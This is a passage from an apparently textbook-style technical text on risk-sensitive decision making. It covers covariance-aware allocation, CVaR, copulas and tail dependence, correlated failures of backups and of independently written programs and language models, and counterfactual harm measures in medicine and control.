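Kaya and colleagues tested such an allocation in their August 2026 paper. Traffic can take a safe route or either of two ridge routes, and a shared wind determines all three returns. The last column is the return from sending half the traffic along each ridge:

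| Probability | Safe route | Left ridge | Right ridge | Equal ridge split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 8 | −4 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | −4 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each ridge has a mean return of 2.4 and a variance of 32.64. The mean product of their returns is $0.8 \times (-32) + 0.1 \times 64 = -19.2$, so their covariance is $-19.2 - 2.4^2 = -24.96$.

Kaya and colleagues chose the shares that maximise the mean return minus a penalty for its standard deviation, an objective modelled on Harry Markowitz's 1952 theory of investment portfolios:

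$$\sum_a w_a \mu_a - \beta\sqrt{\text{Var}\Big(\sum_a w_a Z_a\Big)}.$$

They set the risk weight $\beta$ to 0.5 and compared the result with a baseline that keeps the variances but treats every covariance as zero:

| Allocation | Mean | Variance | Score | Score with covariances ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One ridge | 2.4 | 32.64 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| Equal ridge split | 2.4 | 3.84 | 1.42 | 0.38 |

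The best choice is to send all the traffic over the ridges in equal shares with the covariance, and none over them without it. Mixing the safe route with the ridge split doesn't help in either case, because the mixture's score lies on a straight line between their two scores.

The covariance changes the decision only for risk weights between about 0.35 and 0.71. Below that range, both methods choose the ridge split, and above it, both choose the safe route. At a risk weight of 0.5, the split is the better choice if the correlation between the ridges is below −0.52, and here it is −0.76. A designer can calculate this threshold from the means and variances before collecting joint data, and use it to judge how accurately the correlation has to be known.

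Unlike CVaR, the objective can rise when outcomes get worse, because a standard deviation penalises unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones. Suppose both ridges returned 2 instead of 8 in the third wind. The split would then do worse in that wind and no better in any other, yet its score would rise from 1.42 to 1.50.

CVaR also leads to a different choice here. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst tenth of the split's outcomes occurs in the wind where both ridges return 0, so the split's CVaR is 0, above the floor of −4 but below the safe route's 1. In that wind, an allocation's only return comes from its share on the safe route, so a controller that maximises CVaR at this level sends everyone along the safe route, even when given the full joint distribution. The split has the higher CVaR only for $\alpha$ above 0.2. Other couplings of the same marginals could put the split's CVaR at $\alpha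 = 0.1$ anywhere from −4 to 2.

### Who bears the losses

Kaya and colleagues describe the equal ridge split as free of catastrophic loss, because the combined return is never negative. But in the first two winds, half the traffic still gets −4:

| | All traffic on one ridge | Equal ridge split |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of traffic that gets −4 | 40% | 40% |
| Probability that all the traffic gets −4 | 40% | 0% |
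| Probability that some of the traffic gets −4 | 40% | 80% |

A company that owns all the parcels can offset losses on one ridge with gains on the other. If each vehicle carries a different person and −4 stands for an injury, another person's 8 doesn't compensate the one who is hurt. Splitting the traffic could still be worthwhile, for example if the rescue service can cope with half of it but not all. An operator that has to shut down after any accident would prefer to use one ridge.

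If gains to some people can't make up for losses to others, the designer should apply the penalty to each vehicle's return before averaging. For a penalty function $u$, the average over the traffic is $\sum_a w_a\,\mathbb{E}[u(Z_a)]$, which has no covariance term. A limit on each traveller's risk of injury also depends only on the marginal distributions.

A single vehicle that picks a ridge at random gains nothing from the covariance, because it executes only one action and its return follows the marginals. It gets −4 with probability 0.4, and the variance of its return is 32.64 rather than 3.84. A controller can be said to "hedge" across its actions only if several of them take effect together.

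### Correlation and extreme losses

Correlation doesn't determine how often two routes fail together, so a designer needs a fuller description of the dependence, such as a copula. A copula is the joint distribution of the returns' percentiles, so it describes how often both routes have a bad day at once, each by its own standards. Combined with the marginals, it gives the whole joint distribution. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann emphasise copulas in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010). They regard correlation as a natural measure for normal distributions and a family of related ones, but argue that risk managers need to look beyond it.

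To sample from a Gaussian copula with correlation 0.5, a program draws two normal random numbers with that correlation, converts each to its percentile, and looks up the return at that percentile in the corresponding route's marginal distribution. For a t copula, before finding the percentiles, the program divides both numbers by the same random factor, $\sqrt{V/\nu}$, where $V$ has a chi-squared distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. When the factor is small, both numbers become extreme together, much as a storm can magnify problems on both routes.

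Tail dependence measures how strongly the extremes go together:

$$\lambda = \lim_{q \to 0} P(\text{B is in its worst fraction } q \mid \text{A is in its worst fraction } q).$$

For the Gaussian copula, $\lambda$ is 0 at every correlation below 1. For the t copula,

$$\lambda = 2\,T_{\nu+1}\left(-\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\right),$$

where $T_{\nu+1}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the t distribution with $\nu+1$ degrees of freedom. With a correlation of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom, the expression in brackets is −1.29 and $\lambda$ is about 0.25. Even with a correlation of zero it would be about 0.08.

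The difference is already large at levels a safety engineer might care about. Each entry below is the probability that route B is having one of its worst days, given that route A is:

| Definition of "worst days" | Independent | Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | t copula, correlation 0.5, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| Worst 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

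A designer who fits a Gaussian copula to ordinary days would underestimate the rate of joint disasters at the 0.1% level by a factor of about five if the t copula were the true one. Small samples won't reveal the mistake. In 1,000 paired runs, ten days fall in route A's worst 1%. The Gaussian copula predicts that about one of those ten is also in route B's worst 1%, and the t copula predicts about three. With 10,000 runs, the predictions are 13 and 29, which are far enough apart to distinguish.

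### When the backup fails too

A backup reduces the probability of failure from $P(\text{main fails})$ to $P(\text{both fail})$ at best. The reduction is

$$P(\text{main fails}) \times P(\text{backup works} \mid \text{main fails}),$$

so the backup's overall success rate matters less than its success rate on the occasions when the main controller fails.

The definition of failure determines whether dependence between steps is harmful. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If they were independent, at least one would fail in 9.75% of runs and both in 0.25%. With the paper's measured correlation, at least one fails in only 8.33% of runs, but both fail in 1.67%. The dependence helps if a run needs both steps to work. If one step were a backup for the other, the dependence would be harmful,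 because both failing is 6.7 times as likely as it would be under independence.

A shared cause of failure can limit the value of backups even when it is rare. Suppose two controllers each fail on 1% of flights. On one flight in 1,000, a frozen sensor feed disables both, and their other failures are independent. Both then fail on about 0.108% of flights, about 11 times the 0.01% expected if all their failures were independent. Adding a third controller that uses the same feed would lower the rate of total failure only to about 0.1%, while fixing the feed would lower it to about 0.008%.

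### Independently written programs

Software is a good place to look for joint failures, because every program can receive the same input. The best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson's 1986 *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. This is an assumption behind "N-version programming", in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The vote makes the system much more reliable if the assumption holds.

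Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect about 126 cases with more than one failure, based on the paper's test statistic.

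The students' programs could share failures without the students copying from one another. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Programs from different universities also shared failures.

Differences in difficulty are enough to produce the effect. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly written program fails on input $x$. Two programs written with no contact both fail on a random input with probability

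$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta),$$

which is higher than independence predicts unless every input is equally hard. Suppose one input in 100 is hard and defeats 10% of programs, while the others defeat none. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs on average, so multiplying the rates predicts one joint failure in a million. The true rate is one in 10,000. This reasoning goes back to Eckhardt and Lee in the 1980s, and it applies equally to two controllers that both find storms difficult.

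Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version systems could still be useful, though less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Of 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs had the same bug. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three instead of the smallest one that contains them.

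Voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the single-program mean would have been 173. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the rest averaged about 416 failures each, because a vote can't remove a bug that two of the three programs share.

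*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems, twelve language models and five programming languages. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference.

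Shared failures were more pronounced on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Their excess over the level expected if failures were independent rose from 2.0 standard deviations to 3.4. Part of that rise must come from the larger number of edge-case tests, since the excess in standard deviations grows with the square root of the number of tests.

For very reliable systems, testing can't establish that failures are independent. If a main controller and its backup each fail on one flight in 10,000, independence implies that both fail on one flight in 100 million. To show with 95% confidence that the joint rate is no higher, an operator would need about 300 million flights without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at such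 levels, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace them.

### Shared errors among language models

The largest recent measurements of joint failure come from language models answering questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The vote did badly because the models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Better models don't necessarily solve this problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

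Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a pool fails on the same question. This rate limits the accuracy of any vote or selection rule, because on those questions there is no right answer to pick. With three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine the rate. For example, suppose three controllers each fail half the time, and every pair is uncorrelated. They never all fail together if the number of failures is always even, but they do a quarter of the time if it is always odd.

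All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%, and a Clayton copula, which has tail dependence, predicted only slightly more, 2.6%. Chen attributes the difference to a common cause that no pairwise measure captures, like the frozen sensor feed above. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Because the 5.2% estimate is based on only 17 failures, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

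Chen also describes an easy mistake in fitting such a copula, which is to use the correlation between two yes-or-no failures in place of the correlation between the normal variables that a Gaussian copula uses to generate them. The correlation between the failures is lower. Using it gave a predicted rate of 0.16%, while a comparable model with the right correlation gave about 2%.

Even when one of the models gives the right answer, the system still has to select that model. In a smaller pool of 15 models, perfect selection would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%. A trained selector achieved about 9% of that gain, a result statistically compatible with no gain. A backup controller has the same problem if the monitor that triggers the switch can't detect that the main controller is about to fail.

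### Learned controllers

There is less evidence about controllers that act in a physical or simulated world, but some of it is encouraging. In *Sequence of Expert*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained driving planners with the same design and data but different random seeds. The planners had nearly identical training errors but differed in which driving scenarios they handled well. Switching between two of them at regular intervals improved performance on a large driving benchmark. The two planners must complement each other, so the method tests the possible pairs on validation scenarios and keeps the best.

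Using different controllers helps less when an input they share goes wrong. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested groups of learned controllers in simulations with a shifted sensor reading, a failed sensor or gradually increasing noise. When all members of a group saw every sensor, the group did not recover. Recovery required randomly hiding some of the inputs, which leaves some members less exposed to the faulty one.

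Separate sensors can also fail from a common cause. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light overexposes a car's camera and saturates its lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) at the same time, greatly increasing the number of safety violations. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults that weather tests would miss. A software fault can freeze or delay the data before the system combines the sensors, and a calibration fault can shift the measured positions while each sensor still appears to work normally.

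These findings favour a backup that differs from the main controller in its method and inputs, not just in its random seed. The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple one that engineers can verify, and a monitor switches to the simple one when the system approaches an unsafe region. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends this architecture to perception. Verifying the simple controller doesn't protect against a fault in the data that both controllers receive, and if the monitor uses the same data, it may not switch.

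A backup that takes over partway through a run is easier to study than an alternative action, because both controllers act in the same run. The operator can count how often the backup succeeds after a handover without knowing what would have happened under another action. This count also includes the difficult states the main controller leaves behind, which a test that starts the backup at take-off would miss. However, there may be too few handovers to estimate the backup's failure rate precisely. If the main controller fails on 1% of flights, 10,000 flights produce about 100 handovers, and even if the backup succeeds in all of them, its true failure rate after a handover could still be 3%.

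## Choosing one action by comparing it with another

A controller that executes a single action doesn't have to balance a split between actions, but it still needs the joint distribution if its rule compares that action with an alternative. Kaya and colleagues define several such comparisons but don't propose a rule that uses them to choose an action. The table gives four candidates, where $Z_a$ is the return of action $a$ and $d$ is a default, such as the action an existing controller would take.

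| Rule | The controller picks the action with | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of superiority | the highest $P(Z_a > Z_d)$ | Often doing worse than the default |
| CVaR of the return gap | the highest $\text{CVaR}_\alpha[Z_a - Z_d]$ | Falling far behind the default |
| Expected regret | the lowest $\mathbb{E}[\max_b Z_b - Z_a]$ | Missing what the best action would have earned |
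| Harm penalty | the highest $\mathbb{E}[Z_a] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0, Z_d - Z_a)]$ | Making things worse than the default would have |

### Winning often

The probability of superiority does not depend on how much an action wins or loses by. An action that is better than the default by 1 in 95% of cases and worse by 100 in the other 5% has a probability of superiority of 0.95, although it returns 4.05 less than the default on average. In the ten-wind example, if the same winds are bad for both routes, the coastal route beats the inland one with probability 0.7, so a drone that chose by probability of superiority would take the coastal route even though it can return −10.

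Comparing actions in pairs can also produce a cycle. Take three-sided dice with the faces {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}, each with a mean of 5. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9, so no die is best. Fixing one die as the default breaks the cycle, but the choice then depends on the designer's default. The controller picks {2, 4, 9} if the default is {1, 6, 8}, and {3, 5, 7} if the default is {2, 4, 9}.

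The dice are independent. Shared chance events can produce a stronger cycle, even among actions with identical marginals:

| Wind (equally likely) | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B in two winds out of three, B beats C in two out of three, and C beats A in two out of three. If B's return were 0.1 higher in every wind, B would be better than A at every percentile but would still lose to A in two winds out of three. A rule that prefers higher returns and uses only the marginal distributions would never choose A over the improved B.

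### Falling far behind

The CVaR of the return gap accounts for the size of the gap. Suppose the drone's default is the inland route. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the coastal route's gap has a CVaR of −8 if the same winds are bad for both routes, and −10 if the inland route does better in the winds that are bad for the coastal route. The default's gap to itself is always 0, so the drone stays inland in both cases.

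However, if the coast is the default, the drone stays on the coastal route, even though that route's own CVaR is −4 and the inland route's is 4. It doesn't switch because the inland route earns less in the best coastal winds, which gives the inland route's gap a CVaR of −4 or −6, depending on the coupling.

This happens because a CVaR is never higher than the corresponding mean. An action with a lower mean return than the default has a negative mean gap, so the CVaR of its gap is also negative, which is below the default's 0. The harm penalty has the same effect because it can only lower an action's score below its mean, and it is zero for the default. Neither rule can therefore move a controller from a dangerous default to a safer action with a slightly lower mean return. A designer who wants either rule to make control safer has to start with a safe default.

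With a safe default, the gap gives a useful guarantee. The floor under the CVaR of a split also applies to a sum, and $Z_a$ is the sum of $Z_d$ and the gap, so

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[Z_a] \;\ge\; \text{CVaR}_\alpha[Z_d] + \text{CVaR}_\alpha[Z_a - Z_d].$$

If the default's CVaR is 4 and the gap's CVaR is −1, the new action's CVaR is at least 3.

### Regret

The expected regret of action $a$ is $\mathbb{E}[\max_b Z_b] - \mathbb{E}[Z_a]$. The first term depends on the coupling between the returns but is the same for every action, so a controller that minimises expected regret picks the action with the highest mean return, as an ordinary controller does, whatever the coupling.

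The joint distribution affects the choice only if large regrets count for more than their size. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, proposed theories of this kind in 1982 to explain choices that expected utility theory doesn't predict. Giacomo Lanzani has since studied a general form, called correlation-sensitive preferences, in which a person prefers $a$ to $b$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi(Z_a, Z_b)] > 0, \quad\text{where } \varphi(x, y) = -\varphi(y, x).$$

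Setting $\varphi(x,y) = u(x) - u(y)$ gives expected utility, because the expression splits into $\mathbb{E}[u(Z_a)] - \mathbb{E}[u(Z_b)]$, which depends only on the marginal distributions. If $\varphi$ is 1 when $x$ is larger and −1 when $y$ is, the rule selects whichever action more often has the higher return. Squaring the difference and keeping its sign gives extra weight to large regrets.

In the three-wind table, A's gaps over B are 1, 1 and −2. Their signed squares sum to −2, so someone who dislikes large regrets prefers B to A, although A does better in two of the three winds. By the same calculation, this person prefers C to B and A to C, so the preferences again form a cycle. An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent among the three actions because their marginals are identical.

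Loomes and Sugden did not regard such cycles as irrational, but the cycles can cause problems in a controller. A drone that repeatedly compares its current plan with one alternative, and uses a little energy with each switch, could go round the cycle indefinitely. Scoring each action by its own distribution prevents this because every action gets a single number.

### Counterfactual harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the most developed comparison rule. It starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are the same, but Richens and colleagues argue that doctors would favour treatment 1 because it doesn't kill anyone who would have lived without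 it.

Their measure captures this difference. If action $a$ led to outcome $y$, the harm is the average amount by which the default would have been better, given what happened:

$$h(a, y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U_d - U_a) \mid a, y\big],$$

where $U_a$ is the utility the person received and $U_d$ is what the default would have given. Before the action, the expected harm is $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, U_d - U_a)]$, and the expected benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. Since any difference equals its positive part minus its negative part,

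$$\mathbb{E}[U_a] - \mathbb{E}[U_d] = \text{expected benefit} - \text{expected harm}.$$

If survival is worth 1 and the default is no treatment, both treatments improve survival by 0.3. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. The harm is 0.1 rather than 0.2 because half of the patients killed by the allergy would have died anyway.

That last step assumes the allergy is unrelated to a patient's chance of surviving untreated. Based on the survival rates alone, the harm of either treatment could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Doctors can tell the treatments apart only because they know how each one works.

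The agent requires $1 + \lambda$ units of expected benefit for each extra unit of expected harm, where $\lambda$ is the harm aversion in the penalty. At $\lambda = 1$, it chooses treatment 1 unless treatment 2's survival rate exceeds 86.7%. If treatment 2 saved 86% of patients, a doctor who followed this rule would still use treatment 1, and 60 more patients in every 1,000 would die than with treatment 2.

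The result also depends on the default action. If treatment 1 is the standard of care, leaving a patient untreated has an expected harm of 0.3, and treatment 2's harm rises to 0.16. Richens and colleagues accept this dependence. In one of their examples, Alice does not harm Bob by failing to give him a set of golf clubs, but a shop clerk does if Bob has already paid for them. Under a simple comparison, a thief would also do no harm if a second thief was about to rob the same victim. For such cases, they use a version of the comparison that holds the second thief's behaviour fixed. Someone has to choose both the default and what to hold fixed, and the same action can count as harmful or harmless depending on those choices.

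Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), are among those who proposed a different definition of harm. According to Richens and colleagues, it compares an action with the best one available for that patient. This makes harm close to regret. By this definition, treatment 1 counts as harming the 16% of all patients who would die on it but survive on treatment 2.

### Harm aversion and risk aversion

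Another example from Richens and colleagues shows how the harm penalty differs from a penalty on risk. Alice has invested \$80 and expects a normally distributed payout with a mean of \$100 and a standard deviation of \$100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds \$10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her \$80. The baseline for measuring harm is leaving the investment alone.

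An assistant that maximises the mean multiplies the investment by 20. One that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean chooses a smaller factor as its risk aversion rises, down to 1.6, and then cancels. It never makes the clever trade, although that trade improves on the default whatever the market does. An assistant that maximises CVaR never makes it either. It multiplies by 20 when $\alpha$ is above about 0.4 and cancels when $\alpha$ is lower.

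The harm-averse assistant makes the clever trade if its harm aversion is above about 11.9. Below that, at 5 for example, it multiplies the investment by 20, as the assistant that ignores risk would. Alice then has a 16% chance of losing money, and any loss is 20 times as large as it would have been, but the expected harm is only \$158, while the mean payout rises by \$1,900.

Cancelling, which many people would call safe, has an expected harm of about \$51, because Alice would often have earned more than \$80. For the same reason, a harm-averse controller can favor continuing over stopping. If a designer wants the controller to land in a storm, the default action should be landing, or the controller needs a separate limit on its own worst outcomes.

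### The drug-dose results

Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia and related disorders. They used a published model, fitted to several randomised trials, of how symptoms improve with the dose, and measured harm against a dose of zero. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With a harm aversion of 100, the chosen dose fell to 17.3 mg. Giving up 0.2% of the average improvement halved the expected harm, and giving up 2% cut it by 90%.

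These percentages look large partly because the harm was already tiny. With the paper's parameters, its formula gives an average improvement of 10.4 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Only about 0.4% of patients would be worse off than without the drug. Because the expected harm is so small, the penalty needs such a large weight to change the dose at all.

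The harm figures also depend on an assumed coupling, in which a patient's random variation in symptoms is the same with and without the drug and so cancels out of the comparison. All the remaining variation comes from random coefficients in the dose curve, which in a combined analysis of trials usually describe differences between trials rather than between patients. The example shows how to calculate a lower-harm dose, but no one has measured how many patients that dose would spare from harm.

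### Harm over many steps

For sequential decisions, Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting a harm penalty from the reward at every step:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R - \lambda h(s, a, S') + \gamma\, Q(S', A')\big].$$

Here $h$ compares the immediate reward with the one the default action would have given from the same state, so it can miss harm that appears later. Suppose a drone is rewarded only on delivery, and a bad choice at take-off leaves it without enough battery to arrive. At take-off, the bad choice and the default action both give zero reward. By the time the delivery fails, the default action would fail too, so the penalty is zero at every step.

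Using the joint return distribution avoids this, because the penalty can then apply to $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, Z_d - Z_a)]$, which includes everything that follows the choice. A network that learns only means and covariances can't calculate that quantity exactly, but it can bound it. If $D = Z_a - Z_d$ is the gap, then $\max(0, -D) = (|D| - D)/2$, and the mean of $|D|$ is at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[D^2]}$. Therefore

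$$\text{expected harm} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{\text{Var}(D) + \mathbb{E}[D]^2} - \mathbb{E}[D]\Big).$$

In the three-leg delivery example, the two routes had equal means and a gap variance of 1, which gives a bound of 0.5 on the expected harm. The true expected harm is also 0.5, since the gap is always 1 or −1. Treating the routes as independent would raise the gap variance to 55 and the bound to 3.7.

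### Why ordinary training can't produce harm aversion

Richens and colleagues prove that a reward designed to discourage harmful treatments without using counterfactuals can always fail. Their result covers any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the observed outcome. If the default and at least two other actions have overlapping ranges of utility, some change in the environment will make that objective harmful, even if the agent retrains afterwards. An objective is harmful in this sense if a policy that maximises it accepts more expected harm for no gain in expected utility.

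The proof relies on changing the coupling. In one environment, the allergy to treatment 2 affects only patients who would otherwise have survived, so the treatment's expected harm is 0.2. In a second, it affects only those who would have died anyway, so the harm is 0. A third treatment also saves 80% of patients, with a harm of 0.1 in both environments. The survival rates are the same in both environments, so the objective ranks the treatments the same way in both. If it favours treatment 2, it is harmful in the first environment, and if it favours the third treatment, it is harmful in the second. If it is indifferent, a maximising policy may pick the more harmful treatment in either environment.

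The theorem guarantees only that some such change in the environment causes trouble, not that every change does. It also doesn't show that a harm-averse agent would do better in practice. The companion result, that the harm penalty is never harmful in this sense, assumes the agent knows the new environment's true causal model. An agent that learned its model from ordinary experience would see identical data in the two environments and make the same choice in both.

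An observer has a similar problem with the agent's own beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how much harm an agent believes its decisions cause, as judged from its behaviour. They assume that the agent has accurate beliefs about each decision's effects and that every outcome is a success or a failure. If the default succeeds with probability $p_d$ and the chosen decision with probability $p_a$, the harm the agent perceives lies between

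$$\max(0,\; p_d - p_a) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(p_d,\; 1 - p_a).$$

The printed theorem gives the limits on the probability that both decisions succeed. If these were the limits on harm, two decisions that never fail would be certain to cause it. With success rates of 80% for the default and 90% for the agent's choice, the agent might believe that it makes things worse in as few as none of its cases or as many as 10%. An auditor can't narrow this range by watching more of the same behaviour.

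### Bounds on the fraction harmed

Even without knowing the coupling, a designer can put an upper bound on how many cases a change makes worse. In *What's the Harm?* (2022), Nathan Kallus considers a website test in which half of the users shown the old page click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have caused half of all users to start clicking and the other half to stop.

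Information about the users can narrow this range, as the weather log did for the two routes' joint failures. If $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ are the success rates of the old and new actions in group $x$, the bounds are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, p_0(X) - p_1(X))\big] \le P(\text{harmed}) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\min(p_0(X),\, 1 - p_1(X))\big].$$

Suppose users fall into two equally large groups. If one group clicks 90% of the time on either page and the other clicks 10% of the time on either page, the change harmed at most 10% of users. If the new page lowers one group's click rate from 70% to 30% and raises the other's from 30% to 70%, the change harmed between 20% and 50% of users. Kallus also developed methods for estimating such bounds when the group rates come from data.

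The lower bound is above zero only if some group does worse on average under the new action. A designer who can identify that group in advance can keep the old action for it and doesn't need a harm penalty.

Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on harm in the penalty when the true harm is unknown. This guarantees the intended degree of caution, but it can lead to worse outcomes. In their example, the upper bound is 0.2 for both treatments. If $\lambda$ is above 1.5, a doctor using the bound would give neither treatment, and survival would be 50% instead of 80%, even though treatment 1 harms nobody.

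### Should a decision depend on outcomes nobody can observe?

Statisticians disagree about whether harm in this sense should affect decisions at all. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that it should, because a doctor wants to know how this patient would respond with and without the drug. Their best case is a made-up trial with the same average result for women and men:

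| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Recover if given the drug (trial) | 49% | 49% |
| Recover if not given it (trial) | 21% | 21% |
| Choose the drug and recover (outside the trial) | 19% | 49% |
| Decline the drug and recover (outside the trial) | 21% | 21% |
| Helped by the drug | 28% | 49% |
| Harmed by the drug | 0% | 21% |

Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose the drug. The last two rows follow from combining the trial data with the data from outside it. If all men took the drug, 49% would recover. Men who choose the drug and recover make up 49% of all men, so none of the men who decline it would recover on it. But 21% of all men decline it and recover, and the drug would have killed them. The trial data alone give no sign that the drug harms anyone.

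Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, reply that acting on these figures leads to more deaths. A doctor who counts harm three times as heavily as benefit wouldn't treat a man, because three times the 21% chance of harm is more than the 49% chance of benefit. If doctors followed this rule, 21% of men would recover, compared with 49% if all were treated. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, make the same point about any rule that weighs harms and benefits differently. In general, more people will die under such a rule than under one that minimises deaths.

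A better way to use the extra data is to ask the patient. If men who want the drug get it and the others don't, 70% recover. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, show that this approach requires only ordinary averages. The drug raises the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would decline it and lowers the rate by 70 points among those who would choose it. They also prove that, in general, trial and observational data together establish that a treatment harms someone exactly when they show that it raises the death rate among those who would choose it or among those who would decline it.

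Both analyses depend on the people inside and outside the trial being alike, which Dawid and Senn consider highly implausible. They cite an arthritis study whose two parts had almost identical protocols. Patients in the two parts still differed at the start, and those on the same drug had different results in each part.

The theorem resolves Mueller and Pearl's example, but not Richens and colleagues' example of two treatments, where the evidence of harm comes from knowing how the treatments work, not from the survival data. If a treatment that sometimes kills and one that never does save equally many patients, a rule based only on survival ranks them equally, and preferring the harmless one does not reduce survival. But testing for the allergy would help far more than harm aversion. Doctors could then give treatment 1 to allergic patients and treatment 2 to everyone else, and 96% would survive.

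Sarvet and Stensrud also object that nobody can check a policy based on harm, because no patient ever learns what the other treatment would have done. Dawid and Senn doubt that this other outcome even exists, unless the world is deterministic. Both objections are much weaker for a controller with a complete record of the wind, because an engineer can calculate the return the default route would have given on each flight and compare the predicted harm with the result.

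The objection about costs remains. Beckers and colleagues treat Mueller and Pearl's weighting as a generalisation of the standard rule, equivalent to the harm aversion of Richens and colleagues. The size of the weight is then a value judgment. A company that owns all its parcels has little reason to lose more of them overall in order to lose fewer that the default would have saved. An operator has a stronger reason if its new controller puts different people at risk than the old one did, because the people harmed are not the ones who benefit.

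## Finding brittle choices

Comparing actions requires estimates of their returns, and estimates contain errors. If the drone's estimated mean return is 5.1 inland and 5.0 along the coast, an error of a little over 0.1 in the difference is enough to make it choose the coast. A choice is brittle if a small estimation error, perturbation or training update would reverse it and make outcomes meaningfully worse.

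The definition includes how much a reversal lowers the return, because many reversals are harmless. Once a Pong player has hit a winning shot, a network can rank the remaining paddle moves in any order without affecting the score.

### How a small error becomes costly

Suppose every estimated mean is within $\varepsilon$ of the true mean. A worse action can then have the highest estimate only if its true mean is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best, so one wrong choice lowers the mean return by at most $2\varepsilon$. If the agent chooses wrongly at every step, the loss can be as large as $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 4, compared with 0.2 for a single mistake.

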